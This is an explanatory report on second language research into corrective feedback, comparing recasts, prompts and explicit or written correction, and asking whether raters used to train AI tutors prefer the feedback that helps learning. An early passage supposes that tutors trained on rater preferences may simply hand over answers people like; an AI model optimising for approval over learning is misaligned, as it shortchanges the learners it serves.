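# Whether human raters prefer the corrective feedback that second language research finds effective

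## What is corrective feedback, and whose preferences are at issue?

Corrective feedback is any response to a learner's utterance or text that signals or repairs a language error. A teacher who hears "Yesterday she go to work" and replies "You need the past tense" is giving corrective feedback, and so is a chatbot that replies "Oh, she went to work?" Researchers in second language acquisition (the study of how people learn languages after their first) have argued about such replies for decades. The linguist Stephen Krashen called error correction "a serious mistake" in 1982. Ellis (2009), in *Corrective Feedback and Teacher Development*, reviewed the debate and reported that research had shifted from whether correction works to which kind works best.

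These researchers ultimately want to know what the learner can do later. Developers of AI tutors often judge a tutor by whether someone who reads its reply thinks the reply is good. In the usual procedure, raters compare or score a model's replies, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. The tutor model then produces new replies, the reward model scores them, and further training shifts the tutor towards replies that score well.

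Google used this procedure in *LearnLM* (2024), but its raters labelled replies by how well the replies followed teaching instructions that a developer gives the AI model in advance, such as "do not give away the answer". This is a narrower question than which reply the raters liked. In *TACT* (2026), Yang, Lin and colleagues trained a small English tutor with rewards for picking a suitable teaching move, then had 50 learners rate it. The tutor's mean rating was 5.54 out of 7, the highest in the comparison. This rating measures what learners thought of the tutor rather than what they learned from it.

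There is some reason to worry that the replies raters prefer are not the ones that best help learners. *Clause Encounters of the Third Kind* (Šekrst and Kovačić, 2026) notes in passing that language models typically reformulate a learner's sentence at once, often without pushing the learner to repair it. It also cites a finding from the OECD's 2026 education outlook that students who used general-purpose AI tools handed in better work but then did worse in later examinations. That finding concerns AI help in general and involves no measure of preference, so it cannot settle the question for corrective feedback. But if raters like being given the answer, training on their ratings will produce tutors that give it, whether or not that helps anyone learn.

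### Six replies to one error

Much of the vocabulary for spoken correction comes from *Corrective Feedback and Learner Uptake* (Lyster and Ranta, 1997). Lyster and Ranta analysed 18.3 hours of lessons in four French immersion classrooms around Montreal, where primary school children learned subjects such as science and mathematics through French. They sorted the teachers' 686 corrective turns into six types. Here is an English example of each, in reply to "Yesterday she go to work".

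| Move | Example reply | Right form |
|---|---|---|
| Recast | "Ah, she went to work yesterday." | Supplied |
| Explicit correction | "Not 'go'. You should say 'went'." | Supplied |
| Elicitation | "Yesterday she …?" | Withheld |
| Metalinguistic clue | "You need the past tense." | Withheld |
| Clarification request | "Sorry?" | Withheld |
| Repetition | "Yesterday she GO to work?" | Withheld |

In a recast, the teacher restates the learner's meaning with the error corrected but not pointed out, and the conversation continues. In explicit correction, the teacher gives the correct form and also says that the learner's form was wrong. Lyster and Ranta count a recast with an added comment on the grammar as explicit correction, since the error is no longer corrected silently. In elicitation, the teacher leaves a gap for the learner to fill or asks directly how to say something. A metalinguistic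 clue indicates the nature of the error without giving the correct form, while the broader term "metalinguistic feedback" also covers explanations that include the correct form. A clarification request signals that something went wrong without indicating what, and in repetition the teacher repeats the error, usually stressing the faulty word.

The last column's division between moves that supply the correct form and moves that withhold it matters most for what follows. *Oral Feedback in Classroom SLA* (Lyster and Saito, 2010), a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies), calls the four withholding moves "prompts". After an explicit correction, the learner knows that "go" is wrong and "went" is right. After a prompt, she knows at most that something is wrong and has to recall "went" herself. After a recast, she has heard "went" but may not realise that it was a correction.

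Advocates of prompting think prompts help because the learner practises retrieving a form she half knows. But as Ellis points out, learners can correct themselves only if they already have the necessary knowledge. A beginner who has never met "went" will not produce it, however skilfully the teacher prompts. Lyster and Ranta accept this, and restrict their case for prompting to learners with adequate proficiency. Ellis describes one compromise that researchers have tried, in which the teacher first repeats the error, stressing it, and recasts it only if the learner does not respond.

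Feedback moves also differ in how explicitly they signal an error, whether they are recasts or prompts. "Sorry?" and "You need the past tense" are both prompts, but only the second makes clear that the problem is grammatical. Recasts vary just as much. A stressed "WENT" on its own is hard to miss, while a full sentence with rising intonation sounds like a listener checking that she heard correctly. A study that compares recasts with prompts may therefore in practice compare an implicit recast with an explicit prompt, which makes it hard to know which difference produced the result. Jaemyung Goo and Alison Mackey went further and argued that researchers should stop comparing recasts with other feedback because they are inherently different. Lyster and Ranta published a reply disputing their criticisms of the comparison studies.

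Developers have since used the classification in software. *Practicing a Second Language Without Fear* (2025) describes mixed-reality agents for group conversation, whose model is instructed to vary its strategies, including recasts, repetition and explicit correction. The sample recast turns "He go to school" into "Yes, he goes to school every day", which also shows the weakness of recasts, since a learner could easily take the "Yes" for agreement. Yang and colleagues also drew on Lyster and Ranta for a longer list of 13 tutor strategies, which includes encouragement and just continuing the conversation.

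### The same error on paper

Teachers correcting writing also choose between supplying the correct form and withholding it, but the types of feedback have different names. Ellis sets out the options in *A typology of written corrective feedback types*. In direct feedback, the teacher writes in the correct form, for example by crossing out "go" and writing "went" above it. In indirect feedback, the teacher shows only that there is an error, or where it is. The teacher might underline "go", or put a cross in the margin and leave the learner to find the word as well as fix it. Metalinguistic feedback is most often a code, such as "tense" above the verb, and less often an explanation ("use the past tense for something that finished yesterday"). Ellis sees a trade-off much like the one in speech, since direct feedback guides a learner who does not know the form but requires little mental work,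 and so may contribute less to long-term learning.

A teacher also has to decide how much to correct. Suppose the learner wrote "Yesterday she go to work and forget umbrella." Focused feedback corrects one or a few chosen error types, so a teacher working on the past tense would address "go" and "forget" but not the missing "her" before "umbrella." Comprehensive feedback, which Ellis calls "unfocused," would address all three errors. Both kinds can be direct or indirect.

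Corrective feedback differs from a fluent rewrite, which also changes acceptable wording to make the text sound more natural, as in "Yesterday she headed off to work and left her umbrella at home." No rule of English required "headed off". The result may read better, but the learner has to work out which changes fixed errors and which were matters of taste.

### Repair, revision and learning gain

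Three different outcomes can make a correction look successful, and only one of them is learning in the sense that matters here.

Repair is the quickest outcome to observe. Lyster and Ranta use "uptake" for the learner's immediate reaction to feedback, and "repair" for uptake that fixes the error. Recasts made up 55% of the corrective turns in their classrooms, but only 18% of recasts led to a repair, compared with 46% of elicitations and 45% of metalinguistic clues. Part of this gap arises because an elicitation such as "Yesterday she …?" calls for an answer and a recast doesn't. Also, a child who repeats "went" after the teacher may only be echoing a sound, while a child who stays silent may have taken it in. Lyster and Ranta wrote that claims about learning from their data "remain speculative", and Šekrst and Kovačić repeat the caution when discussing AI tutors.

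Revision is the written counterpart of repair. The learner gets her marked text back and produces a cleaner draft. Learners are fairly good at this. In a study of 146 essays that Ellis summarises, students eliminated about 80% of the errors their teachers had marked, sometimes by deleting the passage. *Error correction, revision, and learning* (Truscott and Hsu, 2008) tested whether such success predicts learning. Students wrote a story in class and revised it in the next lesson, half of them with their errors underlined and half with no marks. The underlined group did significantly better at the revision. A week later everyone wrote a new story, and the change in error rate from the first story to the second was virtually identical in the two groups. One round of underlining is minimal feedback, so the result is weak evidence about written correction in general, but it does show that successful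 revision is a poor measure of learning.

Learning gain means improvement on a later test of new language use. A researcher might ask our learner some weeks later to tell a story about last summer, and count how often she puts verbs into the past. The timing of the test matters, and Lyster and Saito treat a test within a week of the teaching as immediate and one after two to six weeks as delayed. They also separate four formats: free production, exercises that force the learner to use the target form, choosing among given answers, and judging whether a sentence is grammatical. The format matters because picking "went" over "go" from a list is much easier than saying it in the middle of a story.

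Studies of learning gain often report an effect size, *d*, which is the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread around their average). For example, if learners who received corrections average 14 out of 20 on a past tense test, learners who received none average 12, and the standard deviation is 4 in both groups, then *d* = (14 − 12) / 4 = 0.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average corrected learner does better than about 69% of the uncorrected group.

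The size of *d* depends on which two means a study compares. Suppose both groups in the example averaged 10 before the teaching began. Comparing the corrected group with its own earlier score gives *d* = (14 − 10) / 4 = 1.0, twice the *d* from comparing the two groups, although the other group made half of that gain without any correction. Lyster and Saito keep the two calculations separate. The statistician Jacob Cohen suggested 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 as rough marks for small, medium and large effects. Plonsky and Oswald (2014), in *How Big Is "Big"?*, looked at 346 studies and 91 meta-analyses of second language research and found that effects in the field are generally larger than that, so a *d* of 0.5 is more ordinary there than "medium" suggests. Preference studies often use a different unit, such as the share of comparisons that one reply wins, which cannot be converted into a learning gain.

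### Who is doing the preferring?

"Raters prefer this reply" can mean very different things depending on who the raters are. In this report, they are learners, teachers, paid annotators or AI judges.

Only the learner has direct access to what she was trying to say, whether she understood the correction and whether it embarrassed her. But she cannot judge a correction she did not notice. *AI Twin* (2026), on a system for practising spoken English, cites earlier studies in which learners missed recasts or mistook them for confirmation. A learner who gives top marks to a recast such as "Ah, she went to work yesterday" may be rating how pleasant the chat was rather than the correction.

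Teachers can recognise a corrective move, and they have watched it succeed or fail with other students. In *Evaluating Gemini in an arena for learning* (2025), where educators compared pairs of AI tutors, a specialist in second language instruction complained that one tutor "simply gave the answers". A learner in a hurry might have liked that tutor. But teachers who rate AI tutors may have no actual learner to observe. For the evaluation in *LearnLM*, educators played students in prepared scenarios across school subjects, and other experts read the transcripts, producing 10,192 assessments of 2,360 conversations. Because the educators already knew the answers they pretended not to know, the design could not show whether anyone learned anything.

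Annotators who label replies for a developer see much the same text but may not have the teaching experience. In *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (Petukhova and Kochmar, 2026), four people with master's degrees or higher in language technology or computer science chose between tutors' replies to mathematical mistakes. They agreed well, at 0.72 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This agreement shows that the annotators share a standard, but even higher agreement would not show whether the replies they prefer help students learn.

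AI judges are the cheapest raters, but the evidence so far gives little reason to treat them as interchangeable with people. Petukhova and Kochmar tested three models from 2024 and 2025 on 337 of the human-labelled pairs, and the models matched the human choice between 58% and 66% of the time. Newer models may well do better. *FeedEval* (2026) cites earlier work in which AI judges showed limited agreement with human experts on educational feedback. In *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), native speakers and the model GPT-5.2 scored the same 100 samples of language-tutoring replies across ten African languages. The native speakers generally gave higher marks, especially for pedagogical effectiveness and linguistic accuracy, while the gap was smaller for coherence and naturalness. This may be because an AI judge can assess fluency from the text alone but has to guess whether a reply teaches.

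Raters of any kind normally judge a reply before the learner has taken a delayed test, and finding out how the reply affects that test requires a trial. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in UK classrooms, in mathematics rather than languages. Students who had worked with LearnLM under a human tutor's supervision answered the first question of the next unit correctly 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% for students whose human tutor had worked unaided. The interval around this 5.5-point difference ran from −1.4 to 12.4 percentage points, so even after a classroom trial it was unclear whether the AI tutor had helped more.

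## Which kinds of spoken correction lead to learning?

Researchers have run dozens of experiments on spoken correction, mostly with a human teacher or researcher doing the correcting. They give groups of learners different feedback, test everyone afterwards and usually beforehand, and compare the scores to see how much each group learned. Only a few of the researchers also asked learners which feedback they liked. The experiments leave little doubt that learners who get corrections improve more than learners who don't, but it is much less clear which kind of correction works best.

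### The classroom evidence

Lyster and Saito's 2010 meta-analysis compares recasts, prompts and explicit correction in ordinary classrooms. It pools 15 published quasi-experiments with 827 learners in total. Such studies typically compare existing classes rather than randomly assigned individuals. Lyster and Saito left out 19 laboratory studies, partly because a teacher facing a whole class can rarely correct as consistently as a researcher facing one learner.

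On tests after the teaching, learners who had received corrections outscored control groups by *d* = 0.74 (95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.90). They gained 0.91 over their own pretests, but the control groups also gained 0.39, perhaps because they had seen the test before or were still having lessons. Subtracting the control groups' gain leaves 0.52 for the feedback itself.

The results for each kind of correction are as follows, with 95% intervals in brackets.

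| Correction | *d* against a control group | *d* against learners' own pretest |
|---|---|---|
| Recast | 0.53 (0.32 to 0.74) | 0.70 (0.54 to 0.86) |
| Prompt | 0.83 (0.56 to 1.10) | 1.14 (0.89 to 1.39) |
| Explicit correction | 0.84 (0.57 to 1.11) | 0.60 (0.23 to 0.97) |

Lyster and Saito treated two kinds of correction as different only if their intervals did not overlap. Prompts and recasts barely meet that standard in the pretest comparison, where the interval for recasts ends at 0.86 and the one for prompts begins at 0.89. In the comparison with control groups, the two intervals overlap a good deal. The interval for explicit correction overlaps both others in both comparisons, so explicit correction cannot be distinguished from either prompts or recasts.

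Explicit correction ties for first place in one column and comes last in the other, but the two figures come from different sets of studies, six for the first and only three for the second. The six studies also tested quite different kinds of feedback under that name. In four of them, the teacher lured learners into an error, wrote it on the board, crossed it out, wrote the right form and briefly explained it. In a fifth, which lasted a school year, the only example of the teacher's feedback is "How many times?", which Lyster and Saito admit works more like a prompt. Younghee Sheen's was the only study in which a teacher supplied the right form while learners retold a story, and the correction included an explanation of the rule. So we can learn little from these averages about a tutor who simply says "Not 'go'. You should say 'went'."

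The effect of correction also depended on the kind of test. Compared with control groups, it was 0.97 when learners spoke or wrote freely, 0.70 on exercises that required the target form, and 0.45 when they judged whether sentences were grammatical. The difference between free production and judgement was significant. Lyster and Saito suggest that learners who receive correction while using the language can apply it most easily in similar conditions. They had too few studies to break these results down by kind of correction, so it remains unclear whether the advantage of prompts holds in free conversation.

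The gains also seem to last. The effect was 0.63 on immediate tests and 0.84 on delayed ones, although the intervals overlap and only ten of the studies had a delayed test. In 14 of the 15 studies, the researchers designed activities to draw out the target form, which gave the teacher many chances to correct it. A learner who chats freely with a tutor may receive the same correction much less often.

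### Why other meta-analyses disagree

Other meta-analyses also found that correction helps, but they did not reproduce this ranking. Lyster and Saito report that Jane Russell and Nina Spada's 2006 meta-analysis found an effect of 1.16 across 15 studies, ten of them on oral feedback. Russell and Spada thought the evidence was too limited to rank the types of feedback. Alison Mackey and Jaemyung Goo's 2007 meta-analysis of 28 interaction studies found that feedback had an effect of 0.71 on immediate tests and 1.09 on delayed ones. Mackey and Goo were also reluctant to say which type worked best.

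Mackey and Goo also found larger effects in laboratories than in classrooms. The effect was 0.96 in laboratories and 0.57 in classrooms on immediate tests, and 1.20 and 0.76 on the most delayed tests. For recasts alone they found 0.96, well above the 0.53 in Lyster and Saito's classrooms. Lyster and Saito attribute the difference to setting, since Mackey and Goo's feedback studies included 15 from laboratories and only five from classrooms. Recasts may work better in laboratories because a learner alone with a researcher, who recasts the same error repeatedly, is more likely to realise that the recasts are corrections. An AI tutor also talks to one learner at a time, so the classroom figures may underestimate what its recasts could achieve.

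Shaofeng Li's 2010 meta-analysis, *The Effectiveness of Corrective Feedback in SLA*, covered 33 studies, including 11 doctoral dissertations, and found a medium overall effect, again larger in laboratories than in classrooms. The published studies did not report larger effects than the dissertations, which is some reassurance that Lyster and Saito did not inflate their estimate by using only published work. But Li also found that the effects of implicit feedback lasted better than those of explicit feedback. A ranking based on tests a day or two after the lesson could therefore favour feedback that is less effective in the long term.

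The estimate for explicit feedback falls much further in Miller and Pan's later meta-analysis, *The Effectiveness of Explicit Corrective Feedback in the Second Language Classroom*, which found an average effect of only 0.25 across 71 comparisons from 22 articles. Individual results ran from −1.92 to 3.19, so the average describes few of the studies well. Despite the title, 35 of the comparisons came from laboratories, where the average was 0.01. Sixteen of these came from one study in which Dutch speakers learned an artificial language from a computer. The eight comparisons from junior high schools averaged 0.88, but all eight came from one study. The laboratory result is the opposite of Mackey and Goo's, and probably has more to do with which studies Miller and Pan included than with laboratories in general.

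Part of the gap between 0.25 and Lyster and Saito's 0.84 may also come from how the effects were calculated. Miller and Pan subtracted the control group's gain from the corrected group's gain. In Lyster and Saito's figures, control groups gained 0.39 and groups given explicit correction gained 0.60, so a rough version of the same subtraction leaves 0.21 for explicit correction. It leaves 0.31 for recasts and 0.75 for prompts. These results are approximate because the control figure is an average over all the studies, but 0.84 still seems a generous estimate for explicit correction.

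### Two experiments up close

*Implicit and Explicit Corrective Feedback and the Acquisition of L2 Grammar* (Ellis, Loewen and Erlam, 2006) describes one of the experiments behind Lyster and Saito's averages. The participants were 34 adults, most of them from East Asia, in three classes at a private language school in New Zealand. The target was the regular past tense, as in "visited" or "followed". The learners already knew the rule, and averaged 75% on a written test that asked whether sentences were grammatical, but only 30% on a spoken test.

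Two of the classes spent an hour over two days retelling picture stories. In one class, the researcher responded to past tense errors with a short recast, so a learner who said "they follow him" heard "Followed". In the other, the researcher repeated the wrong verb and added "you need past tense", leaving the learner to find the right form. The third class had its normal lessons.

For the spoken test, learners heard statements such as "An American invent Microsoft Word", said whether they agreed, and then repeated each one in correct English. Since this draws attention to meaning and leaves little time to think about rules, Ellis and colleagues took it as a measure of what learners can do without consciously applying a rule. The average scores were:

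| Class | Before | One day after | Two weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recasts | 24% | 36% | 44% |
| "You need past tense" | 39% | 50% | 69% |
| No feedback | 25% | 32% | 33% |

After adjustment for their different starting scores, the classes did not differ significantly a day after the teaching. Two weeks later, the class that had heard "you need past tense" was significantly ahead of both others, despite receiving fewer corrections than the recast class (40 against 52). Its advantage extended to verbs that had not come up in the stories. This result is hard to reconcile with Li's finding that the effects of implicit feedback last better, since the advantage of explicit feedback appeared only on the later test.

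The experiment is small, however. The class with metalinguistic feedback gained about ten percentage points more than the recast class on a test with 12 past tense sentences, which is little more than one extra sentence per learner. Each condition had only one class, so any other difference between the classes could have contributed. The third class did not retell the stories, so some of the advantage over it may come from practice rather than feedback.

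Roy Lyster's 2004 experiment was larger and gave learners about nine hours of teaching. The learners were children aged 10 and 11 in French immersion classes (148 according to Ellis and colleagues, 179 according to Lyster and Saito). The experiment targeted grammatical gender, which determines whether a French noun takes "le" or "la". Three groups had lessons on gender. One of these also received recasts, another received prompts, and the third received no planned feedback. A fourth group had neither the lessons nor the feedback.

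The children took four tests soon after the teaching and again eight weeks later, giving eight sets of results. The group with prompts beat the fourth group on all eight, the group with recasts on five, and the group with lessons alone on four. According to the summary by Ellis and colleagues, the difference between the prompt and recast groups was not significant, so these counts don't show that prompts work better than recasts. The group with prompts did do significantly better than the group with lessons alone.

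### The dispute over recasts

In the New Zealand experiment, the reply "you need past tense" worked better than recasts. Ellis and colleagues classify that reply as explicit feedback and recasts as implicit, which makes the result evidence for explicit feedback. Lyster and Saito classify the same reply as a prompt, because it withholds the correct form, "followed", so the result could also be evidence for prompts. Both classifications are accurate, so the experiment cannot show whether the clearer signal or the withheld answer mattered.

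Goo and Mackey (2013) criticize comparisons of this kind because of such confounds. They also object that researchers often compare several kinds of prompt with a single kind of feedback. In Lyster's experiment, the children in the prompt group heard clarification requests, repetitions, metalinguistic clues and elicitations, while those in the recast group heard only recasts. The variety itself might have helped, since a child who missed one signal could have caught another. This objection applies less to the New Zealand experiment, which used one kind of prompt throughout.

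In 2010, Lyster and Saito had already defended treating the four prompts as one category. All four withhold the right form, and a teacher can decide mid-lesson whether to give the answer away. She has much less control over how explicit her reply will seem to a learner, because that depends on the context, the length of the reply and what the learner expects. Mixing prompts is also more natural for her than saying "Sorry?" after every error. Lyster and Ranta's 2013 reply to Goo and Mackey likewise argued for research on a variety of feedback types.

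This is a good defence if the aim is to advise teachers, who need to know whether a realistic policy of prompting works better than one of recasting. It does not help much to explain why one policy works better. It is also weaker for AI tutors, because a developer can instruct a model to use one move with almost the same wording every time.

Another problem is that the learners already partly knew the forms being tested. The adults in New Zealand knew the past tense rule, and the children in Lyster's experiment had lessons on gender before they received prompts, so both groups had something to retrieve. Michael Long, a leading advocate of recasts, objected that "acquisition of new knowledge is the major goal" and that prompts only speed up access to old knowledge. Lyster answered that learners who constantly meet new material also need chances to consolidate it. Both points seem right, but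 experiments on half-known forms can only support Lyster's, because they cannot show that prompts would beat recasts for a form the learner has never met.

### Noticing and retrieval

The two sides have different theories of how correction leads to learning. One starts from the applied linguist Richard Schmidt's idea that learners have to notice a form before they can acquire it. Long and Catherine Doughty think recasts are well suited to helping learners notice. The learner knows what she meant and still remembers her own sentence, so she can compare "she go" with "she went" without interrupting the conversation.

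She makes the comparison only if she realises that the recast is a correction, and learners often don't. Ellis and colleagues cite the linguist Susanne Carroll's view that feedback works only when learners recognise its purpose and can locate the error. On this view, clearer feedback should work better, whether or not it supplies the answer.

The other theory treats speaking a language as a skill, in which learners first know a rule consciously, then apply it slowly, and with practice use it automatically. A prompt makes the learner retrieve the correct form instead of supplying it, as a recast does. On this theory, prompts should help more than recasts even if they signal the error no more clearly.

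Studies of explicit correction could in principle show which of the two theories is right, because explicit correction signals the error clearly but also gives the learner the answer. It should work about as well as a metalinguistic clue if noticing is what matters, and less well if retrieval matters more. Lyster and Saito's comparison with control groups fits the first prediction and their comparison with pretests fits the second, but the studies of explicit correction are too mixed for either comparison to be strong evidence.

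A 2003 experiment by Jennifer Leeman, summarised by Ellis and colleagues, is hard to reconcile with either theory. Leeman taught 74 first-year university students of Spanish to make adjectives agree with nouns. One group received recasts, a second was told when it had made an error but not given the correct form, and a third received no feedback but encountered the correct forms in a way that made them stand out. Only the first and third groups did better than a control group, and they did not differ from each other. Recasts may therefore help partly because they are clear examples of correct language, whether or not the learner takes them as corrections. Signalling errors without correcting them may have failed because these students did not yet know the forms well enough to recall them.

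Prompts look more effective in studies of normal lessons. Gertraud Havranek and Hermann Cesnik followed 1,700 corrections given to 207 university students of English and later tested the students on the corrected items. Prompting students to correct themselves worked best, followed by rejecting the error and then recasting it, and recasting alone worked least well. But students can usually correct themselves only when they already partly know the form, so they would probably have done better on those items anyway.

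### Which learner, and which error?

Comparing implicit and explicit versions of both prompts and reformulations (replies that supply the right form) separates the theories more cleanly. Schenck did this in a 2022 meta-analysis of 13 studies, also accounting for learners' proficiency and whether a feature of grammar resembled anything in Mandarin Chinese. No style was most effective overall. The effects depended heavily on which feature teachers were correcting, and explicit feedback seemed to help most with features that were complex in meaning or sentence structure. For complex features unlike anything in the first language, recasts had larger effects than implicit prompts. This makes sense, since a prompt like "Sorry?" doesn't tell a learner what she got wrong. Still, dividing 13 studies among four styles and several kinds of grammar leaves very few for each comparison.

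Recasts may be the better way to correct pronunciation. *Feedback explicitness, working memory, and explicit knowledge* (2025), a classroom study of Mandarin tones, found that recasts worked better than metalinguistic feedback. A tone is a pitch pattern that distinguishes one word from another, and learners can imitate a pattern they have just heard more easily than they can produce one from a description.

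For vocabulary, however, Tan, Reynolds and Ha's *Oral corrective feedback on lexical errors* reviewed 31 studies and found that prompts were the most effective, while recasts led to the fewest repairs. The repair rates are weak evidence of learning, for the reasons Lyster and Ranta gave.

Learners also differ in how much they benefit from correction. In the year-long study that gave "How many times?" as its example of explicit correction, the class that received extensive correction did no better overall than the class that received little. Students with high previous achievement, a talent for languages and low anxiety benefited most from correction. A tutor that corrects everyone the same way could therefore help some learners a lot and others hardly at all, without changing the average.

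Age may matter too. Lyster and Saito found that younger learners gained more from correction, with age accounting for about 26% of the variation in effects against control groups. But only two of their studies involved children, and those children had received 7.5 and 9 hours of teaching, compared with 90 minutes in some of the adult studies. Lyster and Saito argue that age explains the difference better than teaching time does, but it is difficult to tell from so few studies. In a footnote, they add that the link with age appeared for prompts but not for recasts, so older learners may benefit about equally from both. That would weaken the case for prompts in apps aimed at adults, although the adults in the New Zealand experiment did better with a prompt.

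### Correcting now or later

Most of this research concerns corrections that come straight after the error, but a tutor could also save them for the end of the conversation. Most theories of language learning favour immediate correction, because the learner can compare her error with the right form while both are fresh in her mind. But Lavolette (2014), in *Effects of Feedback Timing and Type on Learning ESL Grammar Rules*, points to two hypotheses from educational psychology that favour delay. One is that a fresh error interferes with learning the right answer, so it is better to wait until the memory of the error has faded.

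In *The timing of corrective feedback in second language learning*, Li, Ou and Lee (2025) review the experiments and conclude that immediate correction generally works better than delayed correction in communicative tasks, though several studies found no difference. The main classroom experiment is Li, Zhu and Ellis (2016), *The Effects of the Timing of Corrective Feedback*, in which 120 eighth-grade learners of English retold two stories. The teacher prompted and then recast their errors in the passive voice, either during the tasks or after both were over. Immediate correction led to better results on a test of grammatical judgement, but the experiment found no effects on a spoken imitation test.

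A laboratory experiment by Diana Arroyo and Yucel Yilmaz, with 45 learners of Spanish using text chat, found the reverse pattern. Immediate correction led to better results on the oral test but made no difference on the judgement test. Both studies therefore found an advantage for immediate correction, but on different tests.

The advantage of correction during a task may come less from its speed than from the chance it gives learners to use the right form in the rest of the task. Li, Li and Qian (2025), in *What Is the Ideal Time to Provide Corrective Feedback*, replicated the 2016 experiment and found that correction between tasks worked better than correction after all of them. Learners corrected between tasks also had to wait, but they had another task in which to apply what they had learned. The advantage appeared for explicit knowledge on the immediate test, so it may not carry over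 to spontaneous speech or last very long.

Delay also does less harm when the correction reminds the learner of the original context. In a 2021 experiment that Li and colleagues describe, 52 Spanish-speaking learners of English either heard corrections during a video call or watched a recording of the call a day later with corrections added. The two groups did not differ significantly, although the effects were larger for immediate correction. Many other experiments gave the delayed group a list of wrong sentences with their corrections, and it is unclear how carefully learners read such lists. Teachers can do more than this, such as reminding the learner what she was talking about and asking her to try again.

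Delayed correction is sometimes as effective as immediate correction, or more so. Another analysis from the project behind the 2016 experiment found that both kinds helped stronger learners equally, but only immediate correction helped weaker learners. In a 2023 study of text chat with children aged about 12 or 13, delayed correction was more effective, especially for vocabulary. The children received feedback on all kinds of errors rather than one chosen form, and Li and colleagues suggest that learners may cope better with so many corrections once the conversation is over.

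### How firm is the ranking?

Prompts seem to work best for correcting forms that learners already half know, but how much better they work than recasts is uncertain. In Lyster and Saito's comparison with control groups, the advantage was 0.30 standard deviations. If that is right and scores follow a bell curve, the average learner who receives prompts would outscore about 62% of those who receive recasts. The published confidence intervals are also compatible with no advantage.

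Estimates of the effect of explicit correction range from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on which studies are included and how the effect is calculated, so its place in the ranking is uncertain. It would therefore be a mistake to train an AI tutor on a rule that always scores prompts above recasts. For "Yesterday she go to work", a prompt is a reasonable first choice if the learner has used "went" before, but a learner who has never met the word needs to be told it.

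## Which kinds of written correction lead to learning?

Researchers still disagree about whether written correction works at all, while the debate over spoken correction is mostly about which kind to use. The results in this section measure accuracy in revised or new writing, not which feedback anyone liked.

### The case against correcting grammar

In *The Case Against Grammar Correction in L2 Writing Classes*, Truscott (1996) argued that teachers should stop correcting grammar in students' writing. He agreed that accuracy matters, but thought that correction does not improve it, takes up class time and can do harm. He did not object to comments on content or organisation.

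Truscott's best argument is that cleaner revised drafts, which teachers take as evidence that correction works, don't show how students will write next time. In a 1990 experiment by Ann Fathman and Elizabeth Whalley, students who revised with a teacher's comments produced better final drafts than students who revised without them. Truscott replied that this only shows that students write better compositions when a teacher helps with those particular compositions. His later experiment with Hsu supports him, at least for underlining, which helped students revise one story but made no difference to the next one they wrote.

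Truscott's evidence that correction fails is weaker than this argument. In a ten-week study of learners of German, Harriet Semke gave one group comments on content, another corrections, and a third both, and told a fourth where its errors were so that students could fix them. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, and the group with only comments on content wrote more fluently than the others. Robb, Ross and Shortreed compared four kinds of feedback, from full correction to a count of errors in the margin, and found no significant differences by the end of the course. Every group in that study received some feedback, but Truscott treated the group with the margin counts as if it had received none, because a count tells a student so little.

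Truscott also read "no significant difference" as "no effect". In Kepner's 1991 study of learners of Spanish, students who received corrections were not significantly more accurate after 12 weeks than students who received comments on content, and Truscott listed this result as evidence that correction fails. Yet in a later paper, *The Effectiveness of Error Correction*, he put the effect size in Kepner's study at 0.39 in favour of correction. An experiment needs roughly 100 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

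The evidence of harm comes from a few studies. In Sheppard's 1992 study, students whose teacher corrected their errors started using fewer subordinate clauses, perhaps because they were afraid of making mistakes. A measure of accuracy alone would not show this, since a learner can avoid errors by writing simpler sentences. However, the corrected students' use of subordinate clauses did not differ significantly from that of students who discussed only content.

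### The replies

Dana Ferris, a specialist in second language writing, defended correction as a useful teaching tool in a 1999 reply. In *The comparative effect of direct written corrective feedback and metalinguistic explanation*, Shintani and Ellis (2013) suggest that she and Truscott could both be right. Correction may teach learners rules they can apply consciously, without changing the language they produce when they aren't thinking about rules. Truscott accepts that correction can help with grammar tests and revision, but he doesn't consider this real knowledge of the language. Still, writers usually have time to check their work, so conscious knowledge would be useful even if it didn't improve their speech.

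Later researchers tested learners on new writing, as Truscott had demanded, and added control groups. In several experiments from 2007 onwards, many on English articles ("a" and "the"), learners who received direct feedback used the forms more accurately in new texts than learners who received none, sometimes months later. Truscott and Hsu's experiment is an exception, but Bruton (2009), in *Designing research into the effects of grammar correction in L2 writing*, disputed its design. As Shintani and Ellis explain his objection, the errors marked in the first story may not have come up in the second. For example, a learner who had just been taught "went" could not show it in a story that didn't need the word.

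Truscott has not changed his mind. In *25 years on, the written error correction debate continues*, an interview with Mohebbi (2021), he said that many of the favourable experiments were too narrow or artificial to matter for teaching. He also objected that some gave the corrected group an extra writing task, so practice alone could explain its advantage.

### What the meta-analyses found

*The Efficacy of Written Corrective Feedback in Improving L2 Written Accuracy* (Kang and Han, 2015) pooled 21 studies and found an average effect of 0.54, which is small by the standards Plonsky and Oswald proposed for this field. Truscott's 2007 meta-analysis found an average effect of −0.155, a slight disadvantage for correction, but it drew on only five studies that compared corrected and uncorrected students.

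Researchers disagree largely because they included different studies. Truscott included only studies in which students used the language to express their own ideas. At the other extreme, Russell and Spada's 2006 average of 1.16 for spoken and written feedback included three studies that measured how well students revised or edited a text with help. These had effects of 1.25, 1.98 and 2.18. Truscott also points out that Russell and Spada entered one result as 0.74 instead of −0.74. If their 15 studies counted equally, leaving out those three and correcting the sign would lower the average to about 0.88. That is still a large effect, although most of the remaining studies were about speech.

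Brown, Liu and Norouzian's 2023 meta-analysis, *Effectiveness of written corrective feedback in developing L2 accuracy*, is Bayesian. It combines the data with a prior assumption about the average effect and gives a range that, if the model is right, contains the true average with 95% probability. The project's descriptive results cover the 50 studies left after removing two with extreme effects. They measure how much more the corrected group gained than the control group, so the comparable figure for spoken correction is the 0.52 from Lyster and Saito's data.

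| Feedback | Studies | Effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 29 | 0.45 (0.23 to 0.66) |
| Indirect, location only | 16 | 0.53 (0.14 to 0.92) |
| Error codes | 17 | 0.48 (0.28 to 0.69) |
| Metalinguistic explanation | 9 | 0.50 (0.10 to 0.91) |
| Direct with explanation | 13 | 0.72 (0.40 to 1.05) |
| Focused | 23 | 0.70 (0.46 to 0.94) |
| Between focused and comprehensive | 12 | 0.35 (0.09 to 0.61) |
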